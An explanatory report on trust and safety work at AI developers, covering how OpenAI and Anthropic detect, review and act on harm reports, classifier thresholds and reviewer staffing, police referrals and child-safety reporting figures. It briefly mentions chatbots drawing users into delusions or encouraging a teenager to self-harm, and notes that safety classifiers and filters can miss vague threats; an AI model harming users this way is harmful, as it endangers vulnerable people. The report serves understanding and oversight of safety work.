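# Trust and safety operations at frontier AI developers: staffing, structure and the handling of harm reports

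## What trust and safety work is at an AI developer

Trust and safety is the work of setting rules for how a product is used, finding breaches and harm, and acting on them. The term comes from online marketplaces of the late 1990s, where strangers had to trust each other enough to trade. Social media companies adopted the term when they began to deal with harassment, child abuse material and violent extremism. AI developers now do this work too. Most of the public evidence concerns OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. Anthropic, which makes Claude, calls its trust and safety organisation the safeguards team. Google (Gemini), Microsoft (Copilot), xAI (Grok) and Meta also offer chatbots to the public.

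*I Tend to Run to Problems That People Run Away From* (Shulruff and Menking, 2026), an interview study of 47 people in the field, quotes an older definition of trust and safety as the study of how people abuse the internet to cause harm, "often using products the way they are designed to work". The last clause distinguishes trust and safety from computer security. A man who has a chatbot write forty messages to a woman who blocked him uses the product much as its makers intended, whereas a thief who breaks into an account defeats the product's design. An international standard adopted the term "trust and safety" in 2025, and its British listing, BSI's *The Safe Framework*, refers to "content- and conduct-related risks". Conduct matters as well as content because a person can do harm over weeks without sending one message that breaks a rule.

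### The main functions

*An Introduction to Trust and Safety*, a lecture for a Stanford course (Stamos, 2026), divides the work into policy and research, product and engineering, operations, and investigations. *Key Functions and Roles*, a guide from the field's professional association, TSPA, lists a dozen functions, including data science and public relations. An invented case introduces the functions relevant to this report. Over several evenings, a man asks a chatbot how to find out where his former partner now lives.

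Policy staff had already written the rule against stalking, and had to decide what counts as stalking, since people also look for old friends. Detection staff built the classifier (a model that sorts content into categories, such as threat or no threat) that flagged his conversation. Engineers built the reporting form, the screen where a reviewer reads the exchange, and the switch that closes an account. Operations staff triage the queue, sorting cases by urgency and severity to decide who looks at what first. They also choose the enforcement, which can be a warning, a restriction or a ban, and escalate cases beyond their authority or expertise. Investigators take the worst cases, look for linked accounts and pass what they learn back to operations and product teams. Legal response staff deal with the detective who later asks for the man's chat history.

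People whose job is to read content usually work in operations. When a company outsources this work, TSPA notes, the operations team often manages the outside firm. Shulruff and Menking write that most trust and safety professionals do not moderate content at all, contrary to the common picture of the field.

Actual jobs also combine these kinds of work. Stamos shows students an OpenAI advertisement for a post that covers operations, investigations and a good part of engineering. The person hired would discover, triage and investigate abuse, respond to incidents as they happen and develop new ways to automate detection.

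### Two kinds of work that share the word "safety"

Alignment researchers look for ways to train models to behave as people intend, and may never see a real user's case. Judging by OpenAI's job advertisement for a *Technical Lead, Safety Research*, the daily work includes setting research directions and working on adversarial training and reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings of answers steer the model. The advertisement lists "T&S" among the other teams the new hire will coordinate with.

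Testing for catastrophic risk is also a separate job, done at OpenAI by the Preparedness team. According to OpenAI's *Researcher, Frontier Risk Mitigations*, the team monitors and predicts what models can do and keeps safeguards against extreme threats on track. It typically asks whether a model could help somebody build a biological weapon, and the company wants an answer before release. Trust and safety staff mostly start after release, by looking at what the owner of a particular account has already typed.

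Trust and safety overlaps with other safety work. Trust and safety staff enforce the ban on weapons work against actual customers. OpenAI's *Program Manager, Safety* also describes a launch process with safety reviews and risk tables, in which the manager works with researchers, product teams and "integrity" staff (another name for trust and safety people). On paper, then, people who know how users misused the last product are consulted before the next one ships.

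Outsiders disagree about how well trust and safety teams communicate with other safety teams at AI developers. In a discussion of what chatbot makers could learn from social media on *Scaling Laws*, an AI policy podcast (Frazier, Sullivan and Iyer, 2025), David Sullivan said he did not think the relevant teams were talking to each other. He meant the teams working on frontier safety, trust and safety, and "responsible AI", which grew out of worries about bias in automated decisions. Sullivan heads an industry partnership on trust and safety and knows the field well, but he was giving an impression and cited no case from inside a developer. The World Economic Forum's *Why we need to make safety the product to build better bots* (2025) also calls the fields "often-siloed", but reports that their practitioners are deeply engaged with each other at working level. Both could be true if staff meet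 at conferences but their managers do not meet when deciding on launches.

### Four ways a case arrives

A user report is a complaint that a person sends to the company about harmful content or behaviour. The company receives one only if someone notices the harm, finds the form and thinks reporting it is worth the effort.

Automated flags mark a conversation or an account for attention without anyone having to complain. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* lists the tools used: classifiers, reasoning models, blocklists and hash-matching. Hash-matching compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known abuse images, so it is precise but cannot detect new ones. Classifiers can detect new material but make more mistakes. Anthropic runs them on both the user's prompts and the model's replies. According to Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting*, the company sent 15,079 reports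 in the first half of 2026 to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, which runs the CyberTipline, the US clearing house for suspected child sexual abuse material. Hash-matching accounted for 12,614 of them and the classifier for new images for 2,018. Only 193 concerned things like grooming or imminent risk to a child, where somebody has to interpret words.

Companies also have people review what their software detects, because the same question can come from a novelist or from someone planning a poisoning, and telling them apart takes interpretation. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) says that automated systems may pick up a signal "without fully capturing intent or nuance".

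An outside notice comes from a body that took no part in the conversation, such as a child protection charity, a regulator or another company that has traced abuse to the chatbot. The sender has often seen something the developer could not, such as a victim or a fake document in circulation. Government demands to remove content also arrive this way, some with a court order. OpenAI's policy for such demands, in force since January 2026, requires an official email address and a clear legal basis, and commits the company to weighing the effect on users' human rights before it complies (OpenAI, 2026).

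A legal request asks for data about a user. In the United States, under the same policy, OpenAI requires at least a subpoena to hand over account details such as a name or payment record, and a warrant or its equivalent to hand over what the person wrote. If someone's life or physical safety is in danger, police can make an emergency request without a court order, provided they explain the danger and why there is no time to get one. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 620 requests for account details, 146 for content and 28 emergency requests for January to June 2026.

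A law enforcement referral, in which a company decides on its own to tell police about a user, is different from a legal request, in which authorities ask the company for information. TSPA's *Trust & Safety Fundamentals* treats the two as separate tasks, and a company could answer hundreds of requests in a year without making a referral. The stakes also differ, because police who send a subpoena already have a suspect, whereas a company whose classifier flags a conversation about an attack may be the only one outside the user's own circle with any sign of it.

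### What is different about a chatbot

Anyone who sees a threat on a social network can report it, but a conversation with a chatbot has no bystanders. According to Anthropic's help pages, users can report an answer they receive from Claude, while members of the public can report only what another user has shared publicly. A user planning a crime will not report himself, and a user whom the chatbot is drawing deeper into a delusion may be pleased with it. Reporting can work much as it does on social media in public spaces such as OpenAI's forums and its store of customised chatbots, but people do not confide there.

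That leaves the model as the only other party to the conversation. Ravi Iyer, who used to work on moderation at Meta, said in a conversation recorded by Frazier and colleagues that if someone kept asking him how to build a bomb, he would become alarmed and tell somebody who might help, and "these models just don't do that". The developer therefore has to detect such requests with software that scans conversations and staff who read the ones it flags. As a result, safety work intrudes on privacy more directly at a chatbot company than on a public platform. Christakis (2026), in *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You*, found that every provider in his comparison reserves the right to have people read conversations, and that only Gemini warns users of this in the interface.

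Some staff at AI developers read users' messages for purposes other than trust and safety. Cox (2026), in *Inside 'Project Lily'*, used leaked internal documents to report that people read ChatGPT users' prompts, some with sensitive personal details, to improve OpenAI's models. A person rating answers for quality may come across a suicidal message, but their task differs from that of a reviewer who opens the same message because a classifier marked it as urgent.

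The second large difference is that a social network hosts what its users write, while a chatbot's developer is answerable for a system that wrote half of the exchange. The content to moderate therefore includes what *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024), discussing chatbots in general, calls "the content they produce themselves". *Generative AI as Digital Media* (2025) argues that moderation is probably much more effective here than on social media, because one company controls both generation and moderation. It adds that companies have a motive for care, since it is unclear whether the laws that shield social networks from liability for users' posts cover a model's output. The argument is sound for the replies themselves, but weaker for what a user does with a harmless-looking reply, or for harm that builds up over months of conversation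 in which each answer would pass inspection.

Because their models generate content, AI developers also have different things to count. The Tech Coalition's *Transparency reporting for generative AI*, guidance from an industry body funded by its members, suggests that model builders disclose how much child abuse material they found in their training data and how many prompts their systems rejected. It also advises them to separate real users' violations from those produced by testers probing the model for weaknesses. Otherwise, thorough testing could be mistaken for a rise in abuse.

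### Acting on the user and changing the model

A developer that learns of harm can warn the user, restrict or ban their account and, in a small number of cases, alert police or a family member. It can also change the model so that it responds differently in similar conversations. This usually means more post-training, the later stage of training that shapes how a model answers and what it refuses.

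As a stopgap, a developer can also block a response during a conversation, which protects that conversation but doesn't change the underlying model. *DSA, AIA, and LLMs* (2025), a study of how chatbots handle election questions, calls this kind of intervention "active" moderation, as distinct from "passive" moderation, which alters the model by fine-tuning. The study recorded active moderation in Copilot and Gemini in July 2024, when a stock refusal replaced the answer.

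The right remedy depends on whether the fault lies with the user, the model or both. If a man uses a chatbot to plan a shooting, retraining the model will not stop him. A ban removes one of his tools, and a call to the police might do more. If a chatbot encourages a desperate teenager to hurt herself, she doesn't deserve a ban, and banning her would leave the model able to give another child the same reply. Many cases call for both acting against the user and retraining the model, as when a user coaxes real attack plans out of a model that should have refused.

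Banning a user is quick and affects one person, who can appeal or open another account. Changing the model takes longer and affects everyone, including historians and crime writers who have good reasons for their questions. The change also may not last. Iyer told Frazier that, according to some research, fine-tuning a model to remove a capability can leave it in the model, where others may recover it.

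Different people usually handle the two remedies. OpenAI's recruitment pages place the team that acts on urgent cases under User Operations, and OpenAI's *Global Safety Response Operations Analyst* describes round-the-clock cover for the highest-priority escalations. A Model Policy team, which OpenAI's *Model Policy Manager* places with Safety Systems, sets the rules for how the model should behave, including on mental health and teenagers' safety. The researchers and engineers who build the model do the training. An analyst who keeps seeing the same dangerous reply can close accounts, but needs someone in another department to stop the model from producing it. OpenAI's *Senior Operations Analyst, User Safety & Risk Operations* says the team turns what it learns from users into "improvements to our products and systems", so the company at least intends analysts' findings to lead to such changes.

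### The evidence and its likely biases

Little of this work is public, and each kind of evidence about it is biased in a different way. Company statements describe how a procedure is meant to work and seldom mention delays or missed cases. Published figures count only what a company looked for and found, so they can omit harm that breaks no rule. Iyer, who once did such counting at Meta, told Frazier that "nice sweater" can be bullying without breaking any rule. Job advertisements and organisation records show what a company wanted on a certain date, but not whether it filled the post or gave the holder any power.

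Staff accounts come disproportionately from people with a grievance or a troubled conscience, and often from people who have left. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help*, for example, includes a former OpenAI worker who felt she had read people's diaries for a living. People who leak documents choose which ones to release. Lawyers write court filings to win, and they begin with the cases that ended worst. Incident reviews are written in hindsight, which makes a warning sign look more obvious than it did in a queue of thousands. Outside tests of reporting channels rely on a few staged complaints, which staff may handle differently from real ones.

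Surveys and interviews miss people who left the field. Shulruff and Menking interviewed 47 people, some of whom they found through other participants, and 45 still worked in the technology sector, in or close to trust and safety. Social media companies have the longest record of trust and safety work, but it mostly concerns posts that other people could see.

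## How developers say they handle harm reports

On 28 April 2026 OpenAI published an account of what it does, from detection to appeal, when someone appears to be using ChatGPT to plan violence. Two months earlier the company had told Canadian ministers that it banned a user in June 2025 without alerting police. That user later carried out the shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. An invented case can illustrate the process. Over two weeks, a man who has lost his job writes to ChatGPT about his former manager. At first he expresses anger, and later he asks when the office car park empties.

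### From flag to appeal at OpenAI

The model responds first. OpenAI trains ChatGPT to refuse to give instructions or tactics for violence, and to leave operational details out of its answers to neutral questions. Separate software scans what the man writes and how he behaves on the service. The company acknowledges that a message, such as the car park question, can look harmless alone but worrying within a long conversation or across several.

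If OpenAI's software flags a user, trained staff read the exchange, the surrounding conversation and the user's behaviour over time. OpenAI limits these reviewers' access to user data and binds them to confidentiality. They judge both whether the user broke the usage policies and whether he might hurt someone. A user who asks for a threatening letter breaks the rules even if he never means to send it, and another may alarm the reviewer without requesting anything forbidden. Reviewers can dismiss a case, lower its priority, treat it as a breach or escalate it.

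OpenAI reserves deeper investigation for "a limited subset" of cases, those with signs of serious real-world harm. Investigators rate the overall risk using "structured criteria", which usually means asking the same questions in every case so that the result depends less on which investigator handles it. OpenAI does not list its questions in the April account. Mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases.

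Once staff decide that a user has committed a bannable offence, OpenAI aims to cut off their access immediately. This aim does not cover the time the case spent in a queue before the decision. The company may also ban the user's other accounts and try to stop them from opening new ones. It does not disclose most bans for violence to third parties.

OpenAI says it notifies police when conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". It says its criteria allow for users who leave out details such as the target, weapon or date. OpenAI can both ban a user and refer them to police. If it only bans them, it can no longer see what they are doing, and they may carry on elsewhere.

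A user banned by OpenAI can appeal by email or through customer support. In its general page on moderation, OpenAI says that it "may" notify users of the reasons for a penalty and "may" reassess the case in light of new information. It reverses the penalty if the appeal succeeds. Both documents cover appeals against enforcement, but OpenAI does not offer a way to contest a police referral in either of them, or say whether it tells the user about one.

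OpenAI reports suspected child sexual abuse material to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children without staff first having to decide that harm is imminent. The center reviews the reports and sends them to police. In November 2026, OpenAI released a new tool for detecting such material, along with interventions meant to interrupt harmful behaviour and direct people to help, as it announced in *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse*.

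### What OpenAI changed after August 2025

Eight months before the April account, OpenAI described a simpler arrangement in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025). The company said it routed conversations of users planning to harm others to "a small team" that could ban accounts. If the team found an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others, OpenAI said it "may" refer the case to police. It said it was not referring self-harm cases to police, out of respect for users' privacy.

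OpenAI has since loosened its test for a referral. In a letter to Canada's AI minister dated 26 February 2026, Ann O'Leary, OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote that reviewers in June 2025 had looked for "credible and imminent planning" in the account of the future Tumbler Ridge attacker and had not found it (O'Leary, 2026). OpenAI then revised its criteria with mental health, behavioural and police experts, so that a user can count as an imminent risk without discussing the target, means and timing of an attack. O'Leary wrote that the company would refer the account if it discovered it today.

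That sentence is more informative than the general wording because it applies the new criteria to a real case. But OpenAI wrote it knowing what the user went on to do, whereas a reviewer has to assess a similar conversation without knowing how it will end, and among many others that look much like it.

OpenAI's wording on referrals has also become firmer. In August 2025 it wrote that it "may" refer an imminent threat to law enforcement, but in April 2026 it wrote "we notify law enforcement". The company also dropped the words "small team" from its account of violence cases, without giving a number instead.

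OpenAI had software to recognise returning banned users, but it discovered the attacker's second account only after the attacker's name became public. O'Leary also promised that the company would improve that software, set up direct contacts with Canadian police and periodically reassess the thresholds at which its systems flag possible violence. Those thresholds matter because a looser referral test can help only with conversations that reach a reviewer.

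For self-harm, OpenAI has mostly added ways to alert people close to the user. In September 2025 it introduced parental controls, which let a parent link their account to a teenager's with the teenager's permission, but not read the conversations. If software and then trained reviewers detect possible signs of acute distress, OpenAI may alert the parent by email, text message or push notification. *Keeping Users Safe in the Age of AI* (2025) says OpenAI would share only what "parents or emergency responders" need to protect the teenager. The mention of responders departs from the August position, although OpenAI did not explain whether it would contact them itself.

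Adults have had a similar option since May 2026. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026), a user nominates another adult, who has a week to accept. If software later detects talk of self-harm that suggests a serious concern, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact and suggests ways to start a conversation with them. A small team of specially trained people then reviews the case. If they share the concern, the contact receives a short message with the general reason and advice on how to check in, but no extracts from the chat.

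The warning gives the user a chance to speak to the contact first. It may also lead some users to stop confiding in ChatGPT. The feature doesn't help people who have nobody to nominate. Users don't consent to police referrals in the same way, which helps explain why OpenAI reserves them for danger to others.

OpenAI alerts parents only if their account is linked to their teenager's, and the alerts now cover more than self-harm. Since July 2026, OpenAI has notified parents if it deactivates a teenager's account over violence, according to Constantin's *ChatGPT teen safety* (2026). In August, NBC Palm Springs' *OpenAI Launches ‘ChatGPT for Teens’ With New Youth Safety Protections* (2026) reported that the company also planned alerts related to eating disorders.

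On 30 October 2026 OpenAI announced that ChatGPT will be able to end a conversation that shows signs that someone is fixating on violence. After several such endings, OpenAI may pause the account temporarily. The change lets software impose a small penalty before anyone has read the chat. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026), a short news item based on the announcement, points out that OpenAI did not define its warning signs. Users whose chats keep ending, such as horror writers, will therefore have trouble working out what to avoid.

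### Anthropic's layers and its investigators

Anthropic describes its enforcement tools in more detail than the order in which its staff use them. In the July 2026 version of its Transparency Hub, it starts with the usage policy, which sets out what customers may not do, and then lists the tools for enforcing it.

Anthropic trains some of its classifiers, which it calls Constitutional Classifiers, on artificial examples that it generates from rules it has written in ordinary language. These classifiers can block harmful material. The newest version examines the text and the model's internal activations, the numbers the model computes while producing an answer. Anthropic says nobody has yet found a universal jailbreak, a general method of getting past the system.

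Another tool steers the model's reply if it might otherwise be harmful. The safeguards team can also restrict or remove an account in real time, or direct the user to outside help. For child safety, Anthropic lists escalating responses: it may automatically modify a request, issue a warning or strike, remove content, or suspend or ban the user. People who show signs of sexual interest in minors may see a message about anonymous helplines.

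OpenAI offers teenagers a restricted version of ChatGPT and can alert their parents. Anthropic requires Claude.ai users to be at least 18, so it disables an account that appears to belong to a minor and reopens it only if the user proves they are old enough.

Anthropic's safeguards team gets information from several sources. Users can report answers in the product or email the company about safety problems. Staff watch public forums, and an outside firm searches open sources and sends alerts about abuse. Employees can report potentially harmful uses of Anthropic's services through their own emergency system and raise general concerns in a forum. Claude is also available through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Anthropic leaves screening for child abuse material on those services to its partners, so its own staff may never see a case that begins there.

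The Threat Intelligence team, part of the same organisation, handles sophisticated misuse. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* sets out its cycle of work, which an invented fraud ring with forty accounts can illustrate:

1. **Detect.** The team gets a lead from detection tools, enforcement staff, intelligence partners or public sources. Perhaps a bank has noticed a run of oddly similar messages.
2. **Investigate.** Investigators read the activity to learn what the fraudsters wanted and how they worked.
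3. **Attribute.** They identify who is responsible, if the evidence allows.
4. **Disrupt.** Anthropic bans the accounts involved.
5. **Strengthen.** The team uses what it found to improve classifiers, policies and product safeguards. The model's own training is not on that list.

Where relevant, Anthropic also shares the findings with governments, partner organisations and the public. The cycle is much better suited to organised abuse, where closing one of the forty accounts too early might only warn the people who run the others, than to a lone user in crisis, when there may not be time to work out who is behind an operation.

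Anthropic has a separate protocol for publicly reported acts of violence or terrorism. Staff check whether Claude produced harmful material related to the attack, follow the news for details such as the attacker's identity, and coordinate with other companies. OpenAI found the second Tumbler Ridge account through a similar after-the-fact search.

According to Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals*, the company warns users whose prompts it believes break its rules, and a member of an organisation it has put on hold can click a button to request a review. Banned users can appeal, and Anthropic reports that about one in ten appeals succeeded in the first half of 2026.

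### Google, Meta, Microsoft and xAI

Christakis found that every provider he compared has the right to read conversations, but this shows little about when they use that right or what they do next. Two comparisons by Susan Aaronson and Michael Moreno cover three of the other developers. The earlier one, *Do Chatbot Developers Act Responsibly toward their Users?* (2026), compares statements about responsible AI from OpenAI, Google, xAI and the Chinese company DeepSeek with their chatbots' answers to questions about user rights and welfare. Aaronson and Moreno argue that AI firms spread accountability among executives and system designers.

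Their method can expose a gap between a company's public position and its chatbot's answers. It provides weaker evidence of how companies handle cases, because a chatbot has no access to its maker's review queue and can describe a procedure that does not exist. *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a later paper by the same researchers on how Anthropic, Baidu and Meta approach violent content. Neither comparison includes Microsoft. Neither follows a case inside a company, so they cannot establish who at Google, Meta or xAI reads a flagged chat first, or who decides to call the police.

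### What starts a case, and how fast someone looks at it

OpenAI's published procedures for its most consequential actions (police referrals, alerts about self-harm and automatic endings of chats) all start from an automated flag. Complaints from users or outside bodies enter through the general moderation process, and OpenAI does not explain how they would join the queue for violence cases.

| Route | What starts it | Time the company states |
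|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: possible violence | Automated flag | None for review or referral; the ban follows "immediately" after a decision |
| OpenAI: alert to a trusted contact | Automated flag | Aims to review in under one hour |
| OpenAI: alert to a parent about acute distress | Automated flag | None in the April account |
| OpenAI: complaint about content | User report or outside notice | "As quickly as possible" |
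| Anthropic: breach of the usage policy | Classifier, user report or staff monitoring | Can act in real time; no deadline for human review |
| Anthropic: organised misuse | Detection tools, enforcement staff, partners or public sources | None |

The only figure in these documents is OpenAI's one-hour target for reviewing trusted-contact alerts, and OpenAI doesn't promise to meet it in any minimum share of cases. People who report a dangerous exchange get no deadline. OpenAI says it will tell them "as appropriate" whether it acted on their report, so some may not hear back.

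### How a threshold sets the number of reviewers

A hypothetical example shows why companies hesitate to promise that a person will look at every worrying conversation. Suppose a chatbot has 100 million conversations a day, of which 100 contain a real threat. That daily total is modest. More than 900 million people use ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), so 100 million conversations a day would be less than one per user per week.

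The company's classifier catches 95% of real threats and wrongly flags 0.1% of everything else. Each day it finds 95 threats and raises about 100,000 false alarms. A reviewer who spends five minutes on each case and reads for six hours a day can review 72 cases, so the company would need about 1,400 reviewers to check every flag.

Fewer than one flag in a thousand is real because threats are so rare. The classifier wrongly flags only 0.1% of harmless conversations, but there are almost 100 million of those and only 100 real threats. An average reviewer would see a real threat about once every fifteen working days, and could easily dismiss it after so many false flags on novelists, gamers and people angry about the news.

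Now the company adds a second filter, perhaps a slower model that reads the whole conversation. It removes 99% of the false flags and keeps 90% of the true ones. That leaves about 1,000 false alarms and 85 or 86 real threats, few enough for 15 reviewers to read them all, with each reviewer seeing five or six real threats a day. But the second filter also removes another nine or ten real threats, which no person ever reads.

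The company could also lower the first threshold. A classifier usually gives each conversation a score and flags those that score above the threshold, so a lower threshold catches more threats but also flags more harmless conversations. Suppose lowering it raises the detection rate from 95% to 99% and the false-flag rate from 0.1% to 0.5%.

| Invented figures, per day | Lower threshold, no second filter | Original threshold, no second filter | Original threshold and second filter |
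|---|---|---|---|
| Real threats that reach a reviewer | 99 | 95 | 85 or 86 |
| Real threats missed by software | 1 | 5 | 14 or 15 |
| False flags for people to read | About 500,000 | About 100,000 | About 1,000 |
| Reviewers on duty | About 6,900 | About 1,400 | About 15 |

Using the lower threshold catches four more threats a day and requires about 5,500 more reviewers. False flags account for nearly all the work, so headcount rises almost in proportion to the false-flag rate. Without the second filter, each extra hundredth of a percentage point in that rate adds 10,000 flags and about 139 reviewers. The number of real threats could double without a company needing a noticeably larger team.

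In practice, managers often have to set detection thresholds to fit the number of reviewers they can afford. With 15 reviewers, a manager can have about 1,080 cases read a day, and if the software sends more, the queue grows. The budget therefore partly determines which threats a person will see. O'Leary promised to reassess detection thresholds, but more sensitive settings would need more staff, a better second filter or a tolerance for delay.

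Five minutes may also be too short for a reviewer who has to read two weeks of conversation. At ten minutes each, the same queue needs 30 people. Even at five minutes, keeping 15 reviewers on duty every day of the week takes at least 21 employees working five days each, before allowing for holidays and sickness. Meeting a one-hour target would also require about four people reading at every hour of the night, even if the 1,085 or so cases came in evenly.

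The second filter also probably misses vague threats more often than explicit ones, because software can more easily recognise a threat with a name, a weapon and a date than one that a user only hints at. OpenAI loosened its referral criteria to cover users who leave those details out, but reviewers can apply the new criteria only to conversations that the filters let through. In August 2025 the company acknowledged broadly similar errors in a related system. It said that its classifiers had sometimes failed to block content because they underestimated its severity, and that it was adjusting their thresholds.

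If ChatGPT automatically ends conversations flagged as violent, OpenAI can respond to every flag without hiring anyone. In the example, though, using the original threshold without a second filter would interrupt 100,000 harmless conversations a day to stop 95 dangerous ones.

### Whether staff follow the procedure

Published procedures don't show how often staff follow them or how long each stage takes at busy times, but the few public cases allow a partial check. O'Leary's letter confirms that in June 2025 OpenAI's software flagged an account, people reviewed it and the company banned it, which broadly matches the published stages. The banned user's second account shows that the software for catching returning users has limits.

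Two referrals by Anthropic raise the question of how quickly it responds. Brinsa, a consultant who writes about chatbot failures, describes the earlier one using local reporting and a police report. On a Friday afternoon in August 2026, a Claude user wrote that he had bought a rifle and named Anthropic's chief executive as his target. The company told San Francisco police at nine o'clock the following Tuesday and banned the account. A spokesperson said the safeguards process had worked as intended, while the man said he had been joking. Anthropic has promised no response time for such cases, so outsiders have no standard for judging the delay.

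In October, deputies in Florida arrested a woman at her home after Anthropic reported a chat in which she allegedly threatened to "shoot up" a sheriff's office, according to *‘You are never truly anonymous’* (Constantin, 2026). Brinsa writes that, according to the woman's arrest report, software flagged the messages, a team of people read them because of their severity, and the company then contacted police. That sequence resembles OpenAI's. The Anthropic case became public through an arrest, and conversations that reviewers read but do not report to police leave no such record.

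Brinsa objects that Anthropic's policies set out what the company may do but not who decides, how fast, by what threshold, or what happens to conversations that fall below it. He does not argue that the company should have kept quiet. Anthropic's help centre partly supports his objection. Of the 18 articles in its *Safeguards* collection, one is about requests from police, and no title refers to the company's own decision to report a violent threat.

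OpenAI has published more about its criteria, but the Pulitzer Center describes a "tiny group" there that cannot keep up with the disturbing messages it has to examine. Sound criteria and careful reviewers would do little for cases still waiting for review. OpenAI has promised to publish anonymised examples and data in its first Community Safety Report. Bot Mutiny says the report is due in early 2027 and will cover the second half of 2026.

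## Published figures and the laws that require them

OpenAI and Anthropic publish figures on child safety and government requests every six months, and Anthropic also reports how many accounts it bans. xAI gave its figures in a letter replying to Chuck Grassley, chairman of the US Senate Judiciary Committee (Fernández, 2026). Meta's total comes from the committee's *Grassley Releases New and Disturbing Information on Online Child Exploitation* (2026) and covers the whole company, including Facebook and Instagram.

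| Company | Period | Unit | Figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | January–June 2026 | CyberTipline reports | 126,597 |
| OpenAI | January–June 2026 | Pieces of content in those reports | 126,226 |
| OpenAI | January–June 2026 | Government requests for account details | 620 |
| OpenAI | January–June 2026 | Government requests for content | 146 |
| OpenAI | January–June 2026 | Emergency requests | 28 |
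| OpenAI | July–September 2026 | Law enforcement referrals | More than 200 |
| Anthropic | January–June 2026 | CyberTipline reports | 15,079 |
| Anthropic | January–June 2026 | Banned accounts | 11.4 million |
| Anthropic | January–June 2026 | Appeals | 398,000 |
| Anthropic | January–June 2026 | Successful appeals | 42,000 |
| xAI | 2025 | CyberTipline reports | Over 135,000 |
| xAI | 1 January–22 April 2026 | CyberTipline reports | Over 127,000 |
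| Meta (all services) | 2025 | CyberTipline reports | Nearly 11 million |

Google publishes a total for its CyberTipline reports but does not separate out those related to AI, according to *OpenAI’s child exploitation reports increased sharply this year*. A company-wide total for Google or Microsoft combines reports from chatbots with those from email, file storage and search, so it can't show what people did with Gemini or Copilot.

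### Police referrals

OpenAI disclosed on 30 October 2026 that it had made over 200 law enforcement referrals in the third quarter. Rijo (2026) points out in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that the company did not say which countries' police it told, how many referrals led to arrests, or how many it had made in earlier quarters.

OpenAI wrote that the referrals were making "a positive difference in disrupting violent plots" and linked to two news reports. One is about a cyberstalking case in Florida, and the other is about a Brazilian farmer who allegedly spent two months discussing with ChatGPT plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which informed Brazil's justice ministry. The authorities held the man for 54 days and released him on 13 August with an electronic tag. His lawyer denies his guilt and argues that OpenAI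 gave investigators only what he typed, without ChatGPT's replies. The case is evidence that a referral can lead to an arrest on another continent. However, his release date implies that he was arrested on about 20 June, so OpenAI must have made the referral before the third quarter began, and it is not one of the 200.

Anthropic gives no count of referrals in its transparency hub, and OpenAI appears to be the only one of the six developers to have published one.

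Dividing 200 referrals by ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users gives about 0.22 referrals per million weekly users in the quarter, or one for every 4.5 million. Both inputs are minimums, so the true rate could be somewhat higher or lower.

This rate does not measure how many dangerous users OpenAI missed. Suppose that OpenAI referred 200 users who were seriously planning violence that quarter. If 250 users were planning violence, it missed 50, and if 5,000 were, it missed 4,800, but the rate is 0.22 in both cases. The rate would also be 0.22 if all 200 had been joking. A rise in the rate would be just as hard to interpret, because OpenAI loosened its referral criteria after the Tumbler Ridge shooting, and looser criteria produce more referrals even if no more users are planning attacks.

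To estimate missed cases, a company has to examine conversations that never reached a reviewer. Reading a random sample would take far too long. In the earlier invented example, with 100 million conversations a day, the software missed 14 or 15 real threats a day. Staff would need to read about seven million of the remaining conversations to find one of them, which would take a single reviewer, at 72 a day, about 96,000 working days. It takes less work to sample conversations that scored just below the threshold. A company can also search its records for people who later attacked someone, as Anthropic does after publicly reported violence. The number of accounts found that way would set a minimum for missed cases.

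OpenAI's Community Safety Report is due in early 2027 and every six months after that. It may include referrals by country, account bans and the number of chats that ChatGPT ends automatically, but Rijo notes that OpenAI has not committed to publishing these figures. No law requires the report, so the company can choose which figures to include.

### Reports of child sexual abuse

Under section 2258A of title 18 of the US Code, a company that becomes aware of suspected child sexual abuse material, online enticement of a child or child sex trafficking on its services must report it to the CyberTipline, which is run by the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC). The law does not require companies to search for any of these, so a company that scans every upload will report more than one that scans nothing, even if their users behave identically.

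Changes in the law also affect the numbers. The REPORT Act of 2024 added enticement and trafficking to what online platforms must report. Platforms sent 8,480 trafficking reports in 2023 and 105,877 in 2025, according to NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (2026). NCMEC attributes the increase to the Act and considers the higher figure closer to the truth.

OpenAI's count has grown quickly too. It sent 947 reports in the first half of 2024 and says it sent 75,027 in the first half of 2025, a 79-fold rise. But the early reports covered 3,252 pieces of content, more than three each, while the later ones covered 74,559, about one each, so the amount of content reported rose 23-fold. ChatGPT's weekly users roughly quadrupled over about the same period, which explains only part of the increase. The rest could come from more misuse, better detection or new ways to upload images.

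Even a piece of content is an imperfect unit. OpenAI says it may report the same image more than once if it appears in different accounts, and that it files supplementary reports when it learns more about a grave case, such as continuing abuse of a child. Anthropic counted 5,005 pieces of content for the second half of 2025 but switched to counting reports for the following six months, when it gave a total of 15,079. The three categories it lists for that later period add up to 14,825, and it does not explain the other 254.

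xAI's 2025 reports illustrate how little a large count can be worth. More than 90% were of no practical use at first because they contained too little information about the user, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee. Fernández wrote that xAI "promptly arranged" a meeting when NCMEC raised the problem, and that by 10 January 2026 it had resubmitted reports on 28,255 users with fuller details. If those users account for all 135,000 reports, xAI had filed nearly five reports per user. The committee's account is less flattering. It says that NCMEC met xAI's staff at their headquarters and still had to take the matter to X Corp., a related company, before the reports improved.

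NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* names xAI among the companies for which more than half the reports lacked enough information to establish where the offence took place, but adds that xAI's reporting improved significantly in early 2026. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley’s Big Tech Investigation Yields Child Safety Results* (2026) says that by August NCMEC had told Senator Grassley that all eight companies in his inquiry, including xAI and Meta, had taken "substantive measures".

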